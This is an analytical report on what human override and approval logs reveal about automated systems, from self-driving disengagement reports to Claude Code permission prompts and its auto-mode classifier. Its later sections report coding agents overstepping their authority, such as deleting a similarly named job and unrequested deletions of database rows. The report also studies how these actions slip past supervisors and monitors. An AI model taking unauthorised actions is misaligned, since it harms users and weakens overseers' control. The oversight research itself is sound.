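Someone who reviews finished work has more time than someone answering a prompt, but may have no warning sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a planted defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39 percent). The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, and from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

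In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would miss it despite looking thorough. Participants produced evidence of the planted defect in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30.

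In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't identify the missed defects absent from a log by asking supervisors how confident they were.

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a system less closely as it proves reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of it within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had involved an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, overrides will cluster after any visible failure even when the system's failure rate hasn't changed, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the system had become more dangerous.

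Similarly, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

The same thing may be happening on a larger scale in open-source software. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

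Yu and colleagues consider habit a better explanation than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved. Staged promotion is risky because of the same ambiguity.

### Takeovers that follow stalled progress

The eight participants in the *Q-OIL* study, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, tended to take over when the simulated robot's progress had levelled off or reversed over the preceding steps. The researchers trained a reference model for each task to estimate how good any action was. By that measure, the robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times.

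The team tested how well simple rules could predict the takeovers. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61 percent of them, and 17.5 percent of its alarms were correct. A rule based on bad actions identified 45 percent, and 11 percent of its alarms were correct. Stalled progress is the better predictor, but most of the timing remains unexplained. The instructions may also have influenced the result, since people were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

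The corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, finishing the task took about three times as many steps as after the best available action, compared with about twice as many when people demonstrated the tasks from the start. In 30 percent of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control. Participants had only two camera views and a simplified controller, so someone standing next to a real robot might do better.

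If supervisors behave like this elsewhere, an operator who uses the override log to find dangerous places will mostly find places where the robot was delayed. A threshold based on the number of overrides would make the grocery robot call for help at a narrow gate where it hesitates, but not at a hidden driveway that it passes quickly, where a car could hit it before anyone reacted.

The poor corrections also weaken the case for handing control to a person in the places with the most takeovers, since the person may do no better there than the robot.

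### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for more than 20 years, but there the human overrides a warning rather than an action. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, a clash with another drug or an excessive dose. A doctor who goes ahead anyway has "overridden" the alert. Overriding an alert is therefore like approving a permission prompt, and an unjustified override corresponds to a missed override of an AI agent.

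In many of these studies, experts judged afterwards whether the doctor had been right to ignore the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of the alerts, and experts considered between 29.4 and 100 percent of those overrides appropriate. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and covered only drug interaction alerts. The average override rate was 79.8 percent, and the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 to over 90 percent.

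Much of this variation comes from the type of alert, according to AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by a US government health agency. In one of the largest audits, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 82,889, and found about half of the overrides appropriate, as the trade publication HealthExec reported. Poly and colleagues report that 92 percent of overrides of allergy alerts in this audit were appropriate, but only 12 percent of overrides of kidney function alerts were.

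People can make mostly justified decisions and still miss many of the cases that matter. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, audited 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. They judged 340 of 355 overrides justified (96 percent). But only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and the doctors had overridden 15 of those. Because relevant alerts were rare, these 15 made up only 4 percent of all overrides, even though they were more than half of the relevant alerts. The exact numbers are uncertain, since the reviewers often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded appropriately. The researchers had also chosen types of alert that doctors frequently overrode.

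Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. The log classed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden, but the patients' records showed 355, because doctors had often withdrawn an order after the alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. A software agent's user could similarly refuse a command and approve an identical one two minutes later. An analyst who counted only the refusal would conclude that the user had prevented the action.

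### People who receive deferred cases

In the galaxy experiment described earlier, people became less accurate on the more common type when the deferred cases were mostly of one type. Before running it, Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on existing data. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two classes made up about 3 percent of the training images. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rare ones.

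In the experiment with 226 people, each participant classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without being told whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of both types. The others saw sets that were 90 percent one type. On smooth images, people were 72 percent accurate when the types were balanced, 62 percent accurate when most images were smooth and 79 percent accurate when few were. Accuracy on non-smooth images also fell when they were the majority.

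This is the reverse of the pattern in airport and cancer screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a reasonable mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical ones. In the one-sided groups, the longer the run before someone changed their answer, the more likely the change was to be wrong. The team looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so the explanation is tentative. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because accuracy didn't fall over the 150 images.

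If an operator hands supervisors only the crossings where the grocery robot should nearly always wait, a supervisor who has answered "wait" 15 times in a row may start to feel that a "go" is due. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning supervisors to expect long runs of the same answer, which might help, but they haven't tested it.

### Correcting a log with a measured detection rate

An operator who has measured the detection rate can use the weighting described earlier to estimate failures from logged overrides. The estimate is reliable only if the operator measured the rate under the same conditions in which people made the overrides.

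Suppose a log contains ten correct refusals from early in users' sessions and ten from after the fiftieth prompt. At the overall refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, 13.6 percent, each group represents about 74 dangerous commands. At the separate rates of 17 percent early and 5 percent late, the early refusals represent about 59 dangerous commands and the late ones about 200. An analyst using the overall rate would miss that more than three quarters of the dangerous commands came late in the sessions. Other tasks may not show a similar decline, since people classifying galaxies showed none.

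Using one rate for different tasks causes similar errors. In Yan's study, applying the average rate of 59.6 percent would give an estimate of about seven attempted phone calls from the four refused, and about 45 attempted posts from the 27 refused. The assistant had actually attempted each 34 times. Rates also vary between people. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues found, one defect fixed by a beginner represents about six defects in total, while one fixed by an advanced programmer represents fewer than two. If beginners work the night shift, the log will make nights look safer than they are.

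Five tasks, ten supervisors and three stages of a session make 150 combinations. Each estimate takes about 320 planted failures, so measuring every combination separately would take about 48,000, which is far too many. A more realistic plan is to assume that long sessions reduce everyone's detection rate by a similar proportion, estimate the effects of task, supervisor and session length from a few thousand planted failures, and check the assumption on a few combinations.

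Feedback from the tests can also raise the detection rate. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the study, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. Practice may explain part of the rise, but several participants said learning about their mistakes had made them check more carefully. The rate may fall again once the tests stop, so an operator who wants to keep correcting the log should keep planting failures at about the same pace for as long as the log is in use.

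## Disengagement statistics from self-driving cars

The longest public record of human overrides comes from self-driving cars in California. From 2014 until April 2026, companies testing these cars had to report *disengagements*, times when a driver or the system switched off the automated driving during a test, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Claims Journal (2020) called the figures the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. But nobody deliberately introduced failures to test the drivers, so the share of failures they caught is unknown.

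### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered every manufacturer with a permit to test on public roads, with or without a driver in the car. A disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure in itself, or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, it counted if safety required someone to deactivate the system. Manufacturers filed a report once a year, covering the 12 months to the end of November.

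The reports therefore mixed overrides with something closer to deferrals, in which the car detects a fault and hands over control. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, 272 of the 341 disengagements in Google's first report came from failures of the technology, such as broken wires or odd sensor readings, and drivers initiated the other 69. The Robot Report noted that the reports for 2020 were the first in which the DMV published who had initiated each disengagement.

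Each entry gave the type of road (such as a street, a freeway or a car park), whether a driver was present, who initiated the disengagement, and a plain-language description of the cause. Companies also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month. They didn't have to give coordinates or break down the mileage by type of road. An analyst could count the disengagements on freeways but couldn't calculate a rate per mile, because the freeway mileage was missing.

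Companies with a *deployment permit*, which allows a commercial service, didn't have to report disengagements from that service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, drove 61.5 million miles in its deployed service between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The last published reports covered just over 9 million test miles in total, nearly half of them in cars with no driver on board to take over. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended the reporting requirement to deployed cars, but the governor vetoed it.

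### Why miles per disengagement can't rank companies or places

Newspapers and companies usually reduced the reports to one number, the miles driven per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog used this number in a press release to compare three companies in the last published reports, which cover December 2024 to November 2025.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
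| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars drove about three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo's. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 percent range is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. But the difference may not come from the cars themselves, and the DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

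Overall disengagement rates can be misleading because companies drive on different roads. Suppose fleet A needs a takeover every 5,000 miles downtown and every 50,000 miles on freeways, while fleet B needs one every 4,000 and every 45,000. If each fleet drives a million miles, with A driving 900,000 of them downtown and B driving 900,000 on freeways, A will have 182 disengagements and B will have 45. B will look about four times as good, even though A is better on both kinds of road.

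Crash rates vary widely by place, even within one company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 crashes of Waymo's cars in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the miles driven in each. Its figures imply about 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco and 10.2 in Austin. The Austin rate is probably too high, because the paper splits recent mileage according to each area's share of Waymo's miles to date, which understates recent driving in a newer market whose share has been growing. Since a crash rate is hard to estimate even for a whole city, public data can't provide a disengagement rate for a single junction.

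Companies also give their test drivers different instructions. One may tell them to take over whenever a cyclist comes close, and another only when a collision looks likely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that drivers differ in how readily they disengage, and that the disengagement rate may fall as they come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed.

Companies then decide which takeovers to report. In a 2016 filing, Waymo distinguished the events it had to report from those in which drivers took control to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic, and from the frequent handovers that involved no failure. This was reasonable under the text of the rule, but another company could classify the same events differently. The Robot Report observed that each company was left to decide what counts as a disengagement. Even the DMV has been inconsistent,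 since it now describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones.

Finally, publishing the number gave companies a reason to intervene less. Waymo advertised an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in a blog post, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), while Nuro's poor figure drew a hostile press release. A driver who waits another second before braking may improve the published number but make the test more dangerous. That makes the number a bad safety measure for companies to compete on, although these examples don't prove that any company told its drivers to wait.

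The measure is also a poor guide to one company's progress over many years. Waymo's miles per disengagement less than doubled, from 11,000 in 2018 to 19,234 in 2025, while the company went from testing with safety drivers to running a driverless service in several cities. By then the statistics no longer included its routine miles, and the remaining tests were presumably on harder or less familiar roads.

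### What researchers found about causes

Disengagements appeal to researchers because they are much more common than crashes. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises an analysis of the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015 and contain one accident for every 178 disengagements on average. If disengagements reliably predicted accidents, a regulator could spot a dangerous fleet long before anybody was hurt.

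The evidence on causes makes this doubtful. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with California's crash reports and found 41 disengagements that were followed by a crash. None of the 41 was caused by a perception, hardware or software problem, yet such problems caused about four fifths of the disengagements in Google's first report. Most of the disengagements in that report were apparently unlike those that preceded crashes, although with only 41 cases, the true share of crash-preceding disengagements caused by system faults could still be as high as 7 percent.

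These causes also depend on how the companies described them. The DMV didn't require standard terms, so the researchers sorted the descriptions into their own categories. For some disengagements involving reckless road users, they couldn't tell whether the driver or the car had acted first. Some disengagements mentioned in crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports. A takeover just before a crash should be the hardest kind to overlook, so companies may well have logged uneventful takeovers at a lower rate.

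Google replayed its 69 driver-initiated disengagements in simulation to find out what would have happened without the driver, and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. By that estimate, the other 56 overrides were precautionary, at least with regard to collisions. A simulation can be wrong about what other road users would have done, but it is still much better evidence of whether the driver needed to intervene than the takeover itself.

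### How little 50,000 miles can show

Under California's new rules, an ordinary car must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before its maker can get a permit to test without one. Suppose a car has five disengagements over that distance, or one per 10,000 miles. If disengagements occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is about 1.6 to 11.7, which is equivalent to one disengagement every 4,300 to 31,000 miles. A rival with two disengagements over the same distance would average two and a half times as many miles per disengagement, but chance could easily produce that difference.

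A perfect record wouldn't prove much either. By the rule of three, no disengagements in 50,000 miles is compatible with a true rate of about one every 17,000 miles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority pointed out in its *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days. It asked for at least a million miles at each stage.

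The distances are much greater for deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

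The industry has since driven distances on this scale. Waymo passed 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But the California State Assembly paper counts two fatalities in the crashes that companies have reported to the federal road safety agency since 2021. With two deaths, the same test would require about 580 million miles.

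At the 2016 death rate for human drivers, about two deaths would be expected in 200 million miles. With so few expected deaths, the fatality record is compatible with self-driving cars being considerably safer or considerably more dangerous than people. Less serious crashes are common enough to support firmer conclusions. For Waymo's 648 crashes, chance alone would change the rate by only about 8 percent either way, which is less than the uncertainty about how many miles the cars drove.

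Almost all of this evidence comes from crash reports and the mileage of deployed cars, whose disengagements nobody had to publish, rather than from overrides. The mileage in the old disengagement reports has been useful on its own, though. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used 23.4 million miles from them to measure exposure for the incidents in a separate AI incident database.

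### The 2026 reform

On 28 April 2026, the DMV abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The table shows what companies must report instead, in addition to crashes and mileage.

| New report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and deployed cars that rely on a person as a fallback |
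| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless tests and deployed driverless services |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | All tests |

Test reports are monthly, and deployment reports are quarterly. According to the DMV's memo *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September.

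The strongest argument for the change is that precautionary takeovers hide increases in failures. Suppose a fleet's drivers take over 100 times a month, 90 times as a precaution and 10 times because the car was about to fail. If a software update doubles the failures, the total rises to 110. Monthly totals of this size vary by about 10 through chance alone, so nobody would notice the increase. If failures were counted separately, the rise from 10 to 20 would be much easier to see.

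Companies made a similar case to the DMV. Volkswagen's American subsidiary suggested reporting harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations instead of disengagements. Waymo wanted experienced companies to report how their crash rates compared with those of human drivers. The DMV refused, because new and small companies don't have enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, but it agreed that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly when a driver is on board. Removing disengagements from the record also removes the incentive to hesitate before taking over, at least where the car is working normally.

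Most entries in the new reports must also give the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres and enough to tell one junction from the next. Deployed services must now report immobilisations, which the DMV previously learned about from social media and the news.

The main argument against the change is that the company decides what counts as a failure. Suppose a car drives towards a lane closed for road works and the test driver takes the wheel. Every sensor and computer was working, so the company might reasonably conclude that there was no malfunction. The takeover was reportable under the old rule because safety required it, but it may go unreported under the new one. Override records are most valuable in cases like this, where the car fails to detect its own mistake. Waymo's robotaxis have driven through construction zones, and the DMV later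 barred them from freeways, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Precautionary takeovers can also be early warnings. If drivers repeatedly take over near road works, the pattern may show up long before a car hits anything. In June 2025, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's streets and public transport, asked the DMV to continue publishing disengagements and to add the location of each one so that independent researchers could look for patterns.

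By December, the agency was objecting to the wording of the replacements, arguing that companies shouldn't get to decide when a travel lane is "active" and that a car waiting half an hour for remote advice might not count as immobilised (SFMTA, 2025). The second objection looks serious. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights that month, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the State Assembly's paper, the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not meet the new definition.

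The agency also complained that hardly any streets in San Francisco have a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so hard braking there will mostly go unreported. Waymo had proposed an even narrower definition of hard braking, which it said would cut the number of reports by over 98 percent. The DMV rejected that definition because it would exclude many relevant near misses.

Companies could instead have reported every takeover with a standard reason code, and the DMV could have audited a random sample of those marked "precautionary". This would have preserved the early warnings and kept them separate from failures. It would also have cost more. Waymo estimated that the original proposal, which included monthly disengagement reports, would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years.

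The reform doesn't solve the exposure problem. Companies must report where a failure happened but not how many miles they drove in each city, let alone through each junction. San Francisco asked for mileage by county and large city, but the DMV didn't adopt the request.

### Looking for clusters within one fleet

Takeover records are more useful to a company studying its own cars, because it knows what it told its drivers, which software each car was running and how often the cars passed each junction. If these stay the same, differences between drivers, roads and reporting habits don't distort comparisons between months, and a sudden change is worth investigating.

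Nuro publicly reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so the average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646. The drop is far too large to be chance. The cars may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful, and only the company can check which explanation is right.

A fleet passes so many places that some will have many takeovers in a month just by chance. Suppose the cars pass 200 junctions equally often and drivers take over once a month at each on average. Even if all the junctions are equally difficult, at least one will have five or more takeovers in about half of all months. The company shouldn't restrict autonomous driving at a junction on that evidence alone, but it can watch the same junction for another month. If there are five or more takeovers again, chance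 is a poor explanation, because a given junction would have that many by chance in only about one month in 270.

A cluster of disengagements may still reflect nervous drivers, a confusing road layout or a real software fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the DMV's data don't reveal the cause of a failure, but that access to the test logs could. Sometimes investigating a single event is enough to find a fault. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. Investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which the software could mistake for evidence that the car was in the wrong place. Pony.ai had corrected the code by the time of the recall, which covered three vehicles.

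## Approval and interruption records of software agents

Software agents can leave a fuller record than test cars, because a log of permission prompts can include approvals as well as refusals. Companies that sell these agents hold such records for millions of sessions. Most published figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

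Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

According to the company, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people changing a default they disliked.

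Neither the number of refused prompts nor the number of interruptions measures how often an agent fails. An analyst who counted only refused prompts would probably see fewer of them as users gained experience, because automatically approved sessions have no prompts to refuse, so the agent would seem to be getting safer. Counting only interruptions would make it seem to be getting more dangerous.

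One result in the study is better evidence that fewer overrides can mean a better agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is useful because it is measured separately from interventions, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

### Why people interrupt

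Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reasons were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

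The last four reasons account for 36 percent of interruptions, few of which are likely to involve a dangerous action. The largest group includes both users who had forgotten to mention something and users who had caught a mistake, and most coding mistakes are harmless if someone fixes them. The 32 percent of interruptions that the table leaves out may include dangerous actions, but if these were common they would probably have their own row. Most users therefore seem to interrupt to get the work done, and only a small share to prevent harm.

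Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). When asked why they intervene, 65 percent chose misunderstood tasks and 34 percent chose risky or destructive commands. The second figure is compatible with Anthropic's, because a third of developers could have stopped a risky command at some point even if such stops are a tiny share of all interruptions. A threshold on the number of interruptions would mostly restrict the agent on badly documented projects and slow machines.

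Claude Code also stops to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. An agent that asks before a doubtful step gives its user less reason to interrupt, so a log of overrides alone can make difficult tasks look easy. If an operator turned off the questions because nobody had intervened in such tasks, users might start interrupting.

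### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. An earlier company post put the approval rate for prompts at 93 percent. If Anthropic measured both approval rates in the same way, the refusal rate for prompts fell from 7 percent to 3 percent.

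The company interprets the higher rejection rate for plans than for prompts as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Its experiment with 1,053 testers supports this, but the difference in rates alone does not, because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan had 16 independent decisions and users objected to each one 3 percent of the time, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent, of plans. This could happen even if they gave each decision only as much attention as they give a prompt.

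The approval rate also can't show how many prompts people read. If a user examines a share *a* of the prompts, approves the rest unread, and approves a share *q* of those examined, the approval rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *q*)

An approval rate of 97 percent could come from a user who reads every prompt and refuses 3 percent of them, one who reads 10 percent and refuses 30 percent of those, or one who reads 3 percent and refuses them all. An operator has to measure attention separately to tell these users apart, for example by planting test commands.

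Few of the refusals are likely to concern real danger. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 13.6 percent of those, as the testers did, then only about 14 of the 3,000 refusals in 100,000 prompts will stop a dangerous command. Even these can be hard to interpret, because a user may be refusing one action or the whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say which they mean, because an agent will often look for another way to finish the task.

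Approvals are probably least informative where agents have the most freedom. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, developers who gave their agents more autonomy in the activity tended to approve the action without close review more often. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67 percent of other developers who did.

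The survey also suggests that a company that pools its developers' approvals should record who gave each one. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1 percent. A boundary based on pooled approvals could therefore depend more on who was supervising the agent than on the work it was doing.

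### How an allow-rule ends the record

Users can also tell Claude Code to stop asking for approval of a kind of action. When a user answers a prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves an *allow-rule*. According to Anthropic's documentation, matching commands then run without a prompt in that code repository, including in future sessions. Approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends.

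An allow-rule expands what an agent may do autonomously on the basis of a single approval. The user judged one command for one task, but the rule permits every matching command on every later task, including tasks where the same command would do damage.

The rule also cuts off evidence about whether it was a good idea. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, in an interactive session the exported log attributes the original choice to the user but lists later matching commands as accepted by "config", a label that also covers company policy and inherently safe tools. The log doesn't record which of these applied, so an analyst can't easily count how often a particular rule let something through. Nobody sees these commands before they run, so their refusal rate falls to zero however badly the agent behaves.

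In non-interactive sessions and programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, the log labels every later action that matches a saved approval as the user's choice, so one click can look like hundreds of human approvals. Until a 2026 update, the software also logged some technical failures of the approval prompt as refusals by the user. Analysts should therefore separate the session types and check the software version before calculating any rate.

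Allow-rules are common and often very broad. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written one for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed any shell command and another 43 percent whose rules had practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

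Claude Code's auto mode partly fixes this. It suspends the broadest allow-rules so that its classifier can check the commands they would have let through, but keeps narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter. The expiry dates and random audits described earlier would also help, as would recording which rule matched each command.

### The 52 overeager actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing that classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

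For ordinary behaviour, Anthropic could use 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. The set of overeager actions is so small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. Many operators have far fewer sessions than Anthropic and might collect a handful of such cases a year at best, which is hardly enough to set a boundary for one kind of action, let alone twenty.

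The classifier missed 17 percent of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95 percent range for the true miss rate is roughly 9 to 30 percent. A fast first stage missed 6.6 percent but would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first stage flags, reduced these needless blocks to 0.4 percent but let through a larger number of dangerous actions.

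The true miss rate may also be higher because the set contains only actions that somebody noticed. In the tester experiment, people caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed than of those it blocked. If the same is true in real sessions, the classifier would miss a larger share of the unnoticed actions than of those in the set.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. An overly broad allow-rule makes the same mistake by treating approval of one action as permission for another.

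Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, so the classifier now makes many decisions that users used to make. Its blocks aren't human overrides, and they would be a poor substitute because most of them could be needless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions will produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 needless ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user. Those prompts might be worth studying separately, since they occur where the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent.

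### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At level 7, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level tested.

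This comparison measures outcomes whether or not the user objected, so it is better evidence about safety than any approval rate. But the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3 and 2.4 even though the two modes were equally safe. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work. Given the tester experiment, a real difference between the modes is likely, but the flagged sessions aren't enough to measure its size.

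The harmful actions in the manual sessions must have got past the user or a rule the user had set up. The permission log would show nearly all of them as accepted, so a system that learned from the log would treat them as evidence for more autonomy.

### Learning a boundary from yes and no

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes learning the boundary from a supervisor's approvals and refusals. Before each action, a program called a gateway estimates the probability that the supervisor would approve it. The gateway allows the action if the estimate is above an upper threshold, blocks it if below a lower one, and otherwise asks the supervisor.

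The model assumes that the supervisor has a hidden tolerance *f*(*x*) for each combination *x* of an action and its context, and that

Pr(approve) = Φ(*f*(*x*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tolerance of 0 means a 50 percent chance of approval, 1 means 84 percent and 2 means 98 percent.

The gateway infers *f* from the answers using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Ou calculates similarity by multiplying three numbers, one for the actions, one for their contexts and one for time. The time factor is exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/λ), where *t* and *t*′ are the times of the two decisions and λ controls how quickly old answers lose influence.

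For example, a user may have approved writing a file to a source folder 50 decisions ago, and the agent now tries to write one to a test folder. If the actions have a similarity of 0.9, the contexts 0.8, and λ is 100 decisions, the overall similarity is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.61, or about 0.44. The old approval makes the gateway more likely to allow the new action, but less so than a fresh approval of the same action would.

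For each proposed action, the Gaussian process gives an average tolerance μ and a variance σ², which measures how unsure the gateway is. The estimated probability of approval is approximately

Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

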